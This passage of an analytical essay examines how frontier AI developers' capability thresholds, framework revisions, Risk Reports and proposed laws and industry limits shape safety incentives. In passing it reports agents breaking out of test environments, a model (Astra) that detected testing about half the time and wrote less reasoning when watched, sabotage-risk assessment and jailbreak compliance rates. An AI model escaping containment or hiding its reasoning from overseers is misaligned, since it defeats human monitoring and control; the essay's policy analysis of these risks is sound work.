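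Since August 2026, Anthropic has asked outside testers of its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to verify that the test environment is sealed before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape, ideally at length, and to confirm that each challenge can be solved. These precautions are sensible after the break-ins, but they use up testing time. If a team had ten working days with a model and spent three on containment, it would have seven left to find out what the model can do. Testers would need earlier access to be as thorough as before, and Anthropic did not promise that in its August post.

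### Developers without thresholds

A comparison with developers that have no thresholds could show how much of this effort the thresholds explain. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of such a developer. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim pointed out that the system card for its v3.2 model, released in December 2025, did not mention any pre-release safety tests. Hashim allowed that DeepSeek might have run tests and kept the results private.

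DeepSeek published safety tests of an earlier model, R1, in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, about eight months after releasing it. So the company tests for safety at least sometimes, but the public may learn the results only after the model has spread. Late results are a bigger problem for DeepSeek than for OpenAI or Anthropic, because anyone can download its models and remove their protections, and the company cannot take them back.

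The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models that same month. With a common jailbreak, the most resistant of these complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the test. The government wants American companies to win, and the centre chose the comparison, but small differences in method would not explain so wide a gap.

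Thresholds are only one possible cause of that gap. DeepSeek has fewer chips than its American competitors, answers to different laws and gives its models away. It was also somewhat behind the frontier, and Hashim doubted that v3.2 was capable enough to be dangerous. A developer in that position can partly rely on tests others have run on stronger models. DeepSeek's models have improved since, so it has less reason to rely on those tests with each release, and its practice may have changed since December 2025.

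Outside grades suggest that having a capability threshold is not enough by itself. For its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risk, asked a panel of independent experts to grade eight companies. The index used 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta and xAI, which both have frameworks with capability thresholds, got a D, as did DeepSeek.

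The experts relied mainly on published documents and companies' survey answers, so a secretive company may score worse than it deserves. Stelling and colleagues' framework scores cover only the written policies. Neither set of scores measures what share of its staff, computing power or time a company gives to safety. A developer could double its safety staff and keep the same grade, unless it also published more about what they do.

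## Whether commitments hold when a threshold is near

A developer can avoid a threshold's requirements by editing its own framework, without moving staff or changing tests. Outsiders can spot this more easily than other kinds of avoidance because they can compare the old text with the new. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published twelve revisions of their frameworks between October 2024 and July 2026. Some added risks or clarified definitions, but at least three loosened a requirement when a model that might trigger it was close to release or already in use.

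| Revision | What it loosened | Nearest model at or near a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them | o3, released the next day, and ChatGPT agent, treated as "High" three months later |
| Anthropic, 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop some employees from stealing model weights | Claude Opus 4, released under ASL-3 eight days later |
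| Anthropic, 24 February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to pause whatever its competitors do | Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, when most tests for the AI research threshold had stopped being informative |

### Correction or retreat

All twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 allow for revisions, and they should, because there is no benefit in keeping a test that turns out to be useless or a requirement that turns out to be impossible. But a company that wants to escape an obligation will also publish a new version and give reasons for it.

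A correction to a commitment should rest on something the developer has learned, and that finding should justify the change even if no model is near the threshold. The correction is more credible if the developer makes it before knowing which model it will affect. If the change removes a protection, the developer should replace it with something outsiders can check. A developer that is fixing a mistake also has little reason to keep the change quiet.

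The timing of a policy change is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. Anthropic revised its policy three times in the 611 days between the first version and the activation of ASL-3. If it had chosen the dates at random, the chance of at least one falling in the last eight days would have been about 4 per cent, so the timing of the May 2025 change was probably not a coincidence. But companies read a standard most closely just before they have to certify that they meet it, so a company acting in good faith would also find ambiguities then.

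Outsiders also lack a fixed standard for comparing versions. Stelling and colleagues argue that a stated risk tolerance, the most risk a developer will accept, would make any weakening visible. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining one. Without one, a reader can see that a company has removed a safeguard but not how much more risk it is now willing to take.

### Employees who could steal the weights

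Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop theft by insiders who have, or can get, access to the systems that process model weights. These insiders could be a large part of an AI company's technical staff.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's staff had disagreed about whether the old standard covered such insiders, which supports the company's case. If he is right, the revision settled a real ambiguity and would have been just as justified a year earlier.

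However, Anthropic settled the question only when the stricter reading would have forced it to delay Claude Opus 4 or admit that its security fell short. It disclosed the change in its change log, but the activation of its new security controls a week later got far more attention. Some of those controls, such as requiring a second approval for access to model weights, also hinder dishonest employees, so Anthropic had not abandoned protection against them.

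The requirement later came back in some form. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February 2026 version says that security must protect against insider threats, and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic evidently still thought insiders were dangerous, so the most likely explanation for the May 2025 change is that the company could not meet the stricter standard in time. That would make the change a retreat, though for a respectable reason.

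Anthropic could have kept the old wording, said publicly that it did not yet meet the strict reading, and set a date to meet it. It could still have released Opus 4 on 22 May under a declared exception. This would have been more embarrassing, but Karnofsky himself argues that embarrassment is what makes public goals work.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

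There is a reasonable argument for the clause. Suppose 100 people try to misuse OpenAI's model and its filters stop 95 of them. If all 95 can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, the filters prevent no misuse but still block some honest customers' requests. But if 38 of the 95 give up because the rival's model is weaker or harder to obtain, the filters have prevented 38 attempts. Whether the clause is harmless therefore depends on how good a substitute the rival's model is, which OpenAI judges for itself.

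The promise to stay more protective than the rival also leaves OpenAI room to weaken its safeguards. If the rival's filters stopped 50 of the 100 attempts, OpenAI's could go from stopping 95 to stopping 60, and OpenAI would still keep this promise. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this. If several developers had such clauses, each could cite the others to justify lowering its own safeguards, and standards could fall step by step without anyone breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening.

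OpenAI adopted the clause the day before it released o3, a model that some critics think had already reached the biological threshold. It did not need the clause for that release, because it classified o3 as below "High". When it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" three months later, it applied its safeguards. The clause may have mattered little so far because no rival has clearly released a system at that level without safeguards. A capable model that anyone could download and strip of its safeguards would test the clause.

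Competition had not changed suddenly in April 2025, so it is hard to see what new information justified the clause. But OpenAI published the clause before needing it, with conditions that would make any use of it public. It is better described as planning for when the company might relax its commitment than as abandoning the commitment. Without the clause, OpenAI could have made the same decision under pressure and with no conditions.

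The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks. OpenAI said it would address that risk through other means, such as its rules for users. Five months later, Google DeepMind published a version of its own framework that includes harmful manipulation and misalignment, according to METR's comparison. Both companies had access to much the same public research, so their opposite decisions suggest that revisions also depend on which commitments a company is willing to accept.

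### OpenAI's rewrite of 2026

OpenAI began another revision in August 2026, the month it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra. The Hugging Face break-in had given the company an obvious reason to change its rules, though the timing looks suspicious. Version 2 calls for security controls while a "High" model is in development, but it requires safeguards against misuse only by the time of deployment. Agents that break out of a test are dangerous before the developer has deployed them.

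What the new text changes will therefore matter more than when it appears. If OpenAI adds duties for internal testing, such as isolating agents and monitoring their messages to each other, it will have learned from the accident. The company's November account of how it manages risk lists isolated test environments among its safeguards during research, which suggests it may add such duties. Raising the threshold for "Critical" would be more worrying, because a company that wanted to keep Astra's successor below that level could do so by, for example, replacing the "many" hardened systems in the current definition with a high number.

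### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy promised to pause if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. It made an exception for emergencies, which the company later widened. Version 3.0 ended the unconditional promise, but Anthropic would still delay a model in some circumstances, chiefly if it had a significant lead over its competitors and saw a serious risk of catastrophe. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, who describes the change as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot show that the risk is low.

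The company's case rests partly on having learned that its capability levels were ambiguous and its security requirements were unreachable. If it had left both the requirements and the promise in place, it would eventually have had to stop for years or break the promise.

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic also said in June 2026 that it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would only change who leads. This claim is probably too strong, since restraint by a single lab still lowers the risk in Gan's model.

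The company had also foreseen competition, since its 2023 exceptions already allowed for it. By 2026, it had become more likely to need those exceptions. The impossibility of meeting the security standard is good evidence that the company had learned something new, but its appeal to competition looks more like a sign that it had expected to withstand the competitive disadvantage of keeping its promise and found that it couldn't.

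Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time magazine in February 2026 that he took the change as a sign that Anthropic thought it had to go into triage, because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He saw this as further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

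His reading does not assume bad faith, and it makes the change more alarming. Pressure could get a company to restore a promise it weakened out of greed, but pressure on one company won't help much if the promise failed because nobody knows how to meet it.

thezvi is less forgiving. He writes that version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and calls the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time, so readers have to trust the company. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who proposed a test. Version 3.0 contains one list of measures that Anthropic will take alone and another that it recommends for the whole industry. If Anthropic fails to follow its own industry list at least while it is ahead, Wildeford thinks voluntary self-governance will largely have failed.

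### What replaced the pause

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, maintain the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and give senior figures a veto over large advances in capability. According to thezvi, those with a say include the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the company's shareholders. Anthropic also said it would "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review of the reports.

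Anthropic had tried out the reports before requiring them of itself. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed whether the company's deployed models might act against people's interests on their own initiative, and put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR, and described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations. The months spent testing the replacement suggest that the company wasn't only looking for an excuse.

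Anthropic has kept to this part of the new policy so far. It published a Risk Report in February 2026 and another in August, and METR reviewed parts of both. Outside review has also had some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR then published an updated review, which anticipated that Anthropic would make changes in the public version of the report.

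A pause, however, would have stopped a model whose risk Anthropic could not control, whereas Anthropic can disclose the risk in a public report and keep the model in use. Without the threat of a halt, the company has only its reputation as a reason to finish its safeguards on time. The reports do at least make a missed deadline more likely to be noticed.

Anthropic acted more cautiously in 2026 than its written commitments required. It kept Mythos from general release for months and later postponed a pre-training run without waiting for rivals, although it had said in June that it would slow down only if they did. Amodei cited the Mythos delay and the company's aggressive biological filters when he answered Calvin's criticism, and thezvi accepts that these decisions were expensive. They are evidence that Anthropic takes the danger seriously. But the company delayed by choice and was free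 to stop delaying, and a promise matters most when the company would rather not keep it.

Calvin also criticises the separate "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic wrote alongside the policy. He says Anthropic was the first company to create one, and he considers it weaker than the policy. It contains no binding provisions on internal use of models. The reason may be legal, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, as Stelling and colleagues note. A company might therefore put modest promises in the document that a regulator will read and ambitious ones elsewhere.

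### How much better a framework could be

A developer that weakens a requirement often says that nobody knows how to meet it. Competitors' commitments can partly test this claim. If another company has already made the same promise, the requirement can at least be written down, although that company may not know how to meet it either.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they recorded a score, the passage that supported it and a suggestion for improvement. They then combined the highest scores that any company had reached on each criterion. A company that adopted all of these best practices would score 54 per cent, three times the median and well above the highest actual score, Anthropic's 34 per cent.

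| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy established practice from other industries. They can appoint an executive risk officer or give internal auditors a role without a breakthrough in AI safety. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, and only three other companies mentioned anything similar. The lack of such an officer matters most when a threshold is near, because somebody then has to tell colleagues that a valuable model isn't ready.

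Even the companies' best practices combined score only 39 per cent on risk analysis, which supports their claim that the science is immature. By this standard, Anthropic's 2024 decision to drop its sixfold buffer looks like learning, since no competitor had a better way to measure how close a model was to a threshold. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, so companies with that wording don't need to revise anything when a threshold gets close.

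The researchers found that some revisions had made commitments weaker or less detailed without a clear justification. They concluded that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own learning than for helping others hold it to account. Their scores show whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and another team might have weighted the criteria differently. The scores also predate version 3.0, in which Anthropic would probably lose points for the dropped promise and gain some for its reports and outside reviews.

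### AI that speeds up AI research

The threshold for AI research is the hardest to apply honestly. A developer benefits directly when its models speed up its own work, and it has to measure that speedup internally, where outsiders can't see it. If the research becomes fast enough, safeguards for every other threshold may also come too late.

Anthropic has changed how it defines this threshold. Version 2.2 set the lower level at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. By February 2026 that was difficult to test, because models scored so high on most autonomy tests that the results no longer distinguished between them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

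The survey is weak evidence because it was small and the employees were judging their own company's product. Even if all 16 had said that the model could not do the job, up to about 17 per cent of similar employees might have disagreed, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The later definition is "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", as quoted in *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post on the August 2026 Risk Report. This is an improvement because an outsider with access to the data can dispute whether progress has doubled, whereas nobody could usefully dispute the private impressions of 16 people. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report also describes its thresholds in more detail than earlier versions did.

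A large speedup on one task can add little to the pace of research as a whole. In one internal test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. But if such work took up a tenth of researchers' time, doing it 52 times as fast would speed up their research overall by only about 11 per cent, because the other nine-tenths would take as long as before.

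### A factor of almost two

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous systems.

A private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. The private version also included the statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

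METR published its review of this part of the report on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These conclusions are compatible because an early warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. According to thezvi, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and did little research entirely by itself, so people could still notice a problem and stop.

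Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the official review. She wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already, based on her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy. thezvi found the result unsurprising.

METR's separate estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before could put Anthropic on either side of the threshold, depending on how one reads the definition. METR compared the past year with a period, ending in October 2025, in which researchers already had some help from AI. If that help had made them 10 per cent faster, progress is now about 2.1 times the rate without AI. But METR attributes only about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration to AI. If only that part counts, the figure falls to about 1.9 with the adjustment for earlier help, or 1.7 without it.

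The burden of proof may matter more than the exact number. Suppose the best estimate is 1.97 and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure is above two is then about 46 per cent. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high, and the best estimate is instead 1.8, the chance is still about 25 per cent. "Not yet by a factor of 2" fairly describes the more likely case, but Anthropic had not ruled out that the threshold had been crossed.

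In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the biological threshold. In August 2026, it privately considered it plausible that the automated research threshold had been crossed, but publicly reported that it had not. Anthropic could argue that finished safeguards were available in the earlier case, whereas nobody has an equally clear set of protections for automated research. Even so, the company did not resolve the doubt in favour of public safety, as it had fifteen months earlier, and comparing only the wording of the thresholds would not reveal this change.

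Honest error could explain part of this. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's published estimate in late September was at least 1.5 times, so people without a reason to play down the result had also forecast too low. The difference between the public and private versions of the August report is harder to explain as a forecasting error, because the company already had the doubts it left out of the public version.

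### Reviews on the company's terms

METR could point out that difference only because Anthropic let it read the private report. Anthropic's terms for such access have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. According to thezvi, they doubted the method but agreed that the risk was low.

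METR had much more of Anthropic's data for the November review. Anthropic could still redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether they affected its findings. That right is valuable because it lets readers see which conclusions rest on evidence they can't check, though they still can't judge how good that evidence is.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, replied to METR on the day its findings came out. He wrote, in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He did not dispute that the threshold might have been crossed. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed, where it stood against its policy, and new steps on safety and security.

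Amodei's essay of 30 November did announce new steps, including the 14-day wait before a new model can help build its successors. That wait directly addresses the danger behind the AI research threshold. The part of its policy that Anthropic reportedly activated before its stock market listing may concern the same threshold. If Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold in July, that would mean the August report was wrong within weeks of its cut-off. If it chose a date in the autumn, it would have to show what had changed since July, and much of the evidence for that is in the passages it redacted.

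## Whether shared or legal thresholds would change the incentives

Anthropic wrote its own threshold for AI research, measured its progress against it and decided how much of the evidence the public could see. A law or an agreement between companies could take some of those decisions away from the developer. It could also make a promise to wait easier to keep, because a developer falls less far behind if its rivals have to wait too. The laws passed so far make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but they don't require anyone to wait. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed limits that would require developers to wait.

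### What the laws require

The laws cover models based on how much computation was used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations and apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

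| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, test models against attack, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
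| RAISE Act | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation. He says Anthropic supported such laws because the exact dangers were still unclear, and stricter rules might have imposed useless paperwork while missing the real risks.

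Business Standard points out that the European, Californian and New York laws do not limit how quickly models can improve themselves. They also let developers choose their own capability thresholds. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its thresholds and follow its framework. The developer can still loosen a requirement just before a release, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The risk of being fined for breaking a promise also gives companies a reason to promise less, which may explain why Anthropic wrote a more modest framework for legal compliance.

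The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Developers that sign agree to define risk levels by what models can do, including at least one level that their own models have not reached, and to estimate when their models will reach it. A developer that has given a regulator such a date will find it harder to claim later that it was surprised. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined to in July 2025.

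The American fines are tiny for the largest developers. Anthropic spent about $1 million on computing and infrastructure every half hour in the first half of 2026. A company with $20 billion in worldwide revenue could face a European fine of up to $600 million. In the earlier illustration, a developer saved $30 million by recording a model as below a threshold. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the expected fine for a single violation is at most $100,000 in California and $60 million in Europe. Only the European maximum would deter the developer by itself, but regulators don't always impose it.

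Even large fines have little effect if a company can argue that the duty does not apply. The European duty to report serious incidents depends on the interpretation of one definition, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. It has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

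### Whether developers stay below the triggers

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5, an earlier model. This might look like OpenAI staying below a legal threshold, as some French firms do when they stop at 49 employees to avoid rules that apply at 50.

But the dates don't fit that explanation. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than seven weeks before California's governor signed SB 53. The European threshold was already law, but GPT-4 had probably passed it in 2023. Epoch AI had a better explanation, which was that OpenAI had found that extra computing power improved its models more when used for reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. Doing the same with a larger model would have taken more time and preparation than OpenAI could manage while keeping up with competitors. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to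 use more computing power again.

Measurements that OpenAI published in November 2026 support this account. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measurements show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-5's smaller run is therefore evidence of a change in method, not of an attempt to avoid a threshold.

The largest developers also have little to gain from staying below these triggers. They would have to stop building frontier models to get under 10²⁵ operations. Splitting up the training would not lower the total in California, which counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In Europe, the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the trigger.

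The temptation is greater for a smaller company with a very large model and revenue just under $500 million. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could avoid the main American duties entirely. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal framework that would close this gap by adding a spending test. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic also wanted the government to review these figures every year and eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capability.

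Details of definition and scope can decide whether a law passes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with rules abroad, notes that disagreements over these details may seem small but have often held up legislation.

### OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes a different measure, a limit that developers would all agree not to cross until people can understand and monitor AI systems better. The limit would be based on perplexity "and other measurements".

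Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Log-perplexity is the average loss over a long text the model did not see in training. A lower value means better predictions. OpenAI's main figures come from its own internal code.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
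|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next window | About 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The third column is the exponential of minus the log-perplexity, a geometric average. The differences look small, but the next window is about as far from 0.76 as GPT-4 was from GPT-3.5. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" there but does not know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. A limit on perplexity would apply even to an ability that nobody has thought of, which a test for a known danger could miss.

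The most common objection is that the values are not comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose OpenAI's model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and predicts them with an average loss of 0.76 per token, for a total loss of 190. Another company's model predicts the same passage equally well but splits it into 325 tokens, so its average loss is 190/325, or about 0.58. It would appear well past a limit of 0.68, while OpenAI's model would still be short of it.

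Dividing the total loss by the passage's length in bytes and converting it to bits corrects this problem, giving both models about 0.27 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested this measure for comparisons between companies. Microsoft could already report a comparable value of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model because the model uses OpenAI's tokens and Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Developers would still have to agree on a common test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

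A greater weakness is that the limit covers only pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason before it answers makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi reads OpenAI's figures as showing that most of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pre-training. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop pre-training slightly beyond GPT-4's level, they could probably still have built ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in biology. A limit on perplexity alone would encourage developers to move computing power from pre-training to reinforcement learning, and development might hardly slow.

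In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity would be harder to game than most alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotaged the model's performance on the test text. Stein-Perlman's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that researchers can keep finding better algorithms while developers wait at the limit, so models might improve suddenly when the limit rises or a competitor steals the methods. He would rather limit computing power directly.

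Developers can usually estimate a large model's loss from smaller training runs, so they could plan to stop just short of the limit. With this limit, that would be a success, because they would have held back pre-training, provided they had not rigged the measurement. If all developers published their loss values, outsiders could also see them approaching the limit. thezvi suspects that securities law makes publishing risky for Anthropic so soon after its stock market listing, although Microsoft, which is also listed, published its figure.

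If everyone kept to the limit, a developer that stopped would no longer fall behind in pre-training. But Pachocki proposes an industry standard without legal penalties, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named neither a first limit nor a date. His condition for lifting the limit also doesn't specify who has to do the safety work. If one developer's breakthrough in monitoring lifts the limit for everyone, each has a reason to leave that work to the others. If each developer instead has to show that it can monitor its own model, the first to do so can move ahead before the others.

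### Safeguards before each threshold

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed something closer to that second arrangement. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would change, and developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive threshold. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI has to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They say the company's pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

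According to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, no company wants to slow down alone because going first would put it at a disadvantage. A common rule would remove much of that disadvantage. It would also give each developer a commercial reason to finish its safeguards early, since the developer could not continue without them.

Altman and Brockman want the conditions for the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor a model. Those conditions could be hard to meet. Rodriguez reports that Astra detected that it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Astra might have had to wait under a strict rule, but OpenAI could have pointed to its other safeguards under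 a loose one. The effect on incentives therefore depends on who judges the evidence.

### Amodei's legal waiting period

Amodei's proposal of 30 November would give that decision to government. Diario TI summarises five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Under one, a developer would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic's own version of the wait lasts 14 days.

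The wait would matter most if AI systems could build their successors without people. Suppose a developer needs each model to build the next one, and that work cannot start until the wait is over. The table shows how many generations the developer could complete in a year.

| Time to build a successor | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 8.7 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 14 days | 26 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
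| 7 days | 52 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 1 day | 365 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The developer cannot complete more than about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait, however fast the models get. Today the effect would be much smaller, because people still do part of the work and can use older models while they wait. In the earlier example of a new model every six weeks, a 60-day wait would slow research by 13 per cent and a 90-day wait by about 18 per cent.

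A developer might respond by making fewer, larger improvements, so that each wait delays more capability. It might also split an advance into several updates and claim that none of them is "much more capable". It could also exploit the exemption for safety work, because the same experiment can make a model both easier to control and more useful. Tech Trenches makes this last criticism of Anthropic's voluntary rule, under which the company decides what counts as safety work.

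A legally required waiting period would stop a developer from gaining an advantage by using its newest model immediately, as long as its rivals obeyed the law and regulators could monitor what companies do internally. But it would give the developer little reason to improve its safeguards, because the period would end on the same date however well staff used the time, unless regulators based any extension on what staff had achieved.

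### Thresholds set by an agency

Another of Amodei's principles would provide that reason. In June he wanted mandatory outside tests for models above a compute threshold, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and government power to block a dangerous release. By November he also wanted the government to block training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Diario TI notes that the essay gives no values for them.

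If the agency really could block a model's release, the developer would have much less hope of being excused and so, as in the earlier calculation, more reason to have its safeguards ready early. The American laws do not have this effect, because they let a developer release its model if it publishes its framework and follows it.

If an agency set the threshold, a developer could no longer rewrite it at will, but it could lobby the agency. American banks lobbied for looser rules, and an AI company would have the added advantage of knowing far more about its models than the agency does. It would also still have a reason to test less rigorously if its own results decided whether a model had crossed the threshold. Amodei's other principles address this with compulsory tests by government or licensed third parties, and evaluators embedded at every frontier company.

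thezvi supports these measures but doubts that they will have teeth. He thinks companies could satisfy a rule on risk reports without saying anything useful, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets. Without that access, an agency could fix a threshold precisely and still not know when a model had crossed it.

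### The case against binding limits

Opponents suspect that the leading companies want rules to protect themselves. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the argument of Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* connects this suspicion to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire their regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

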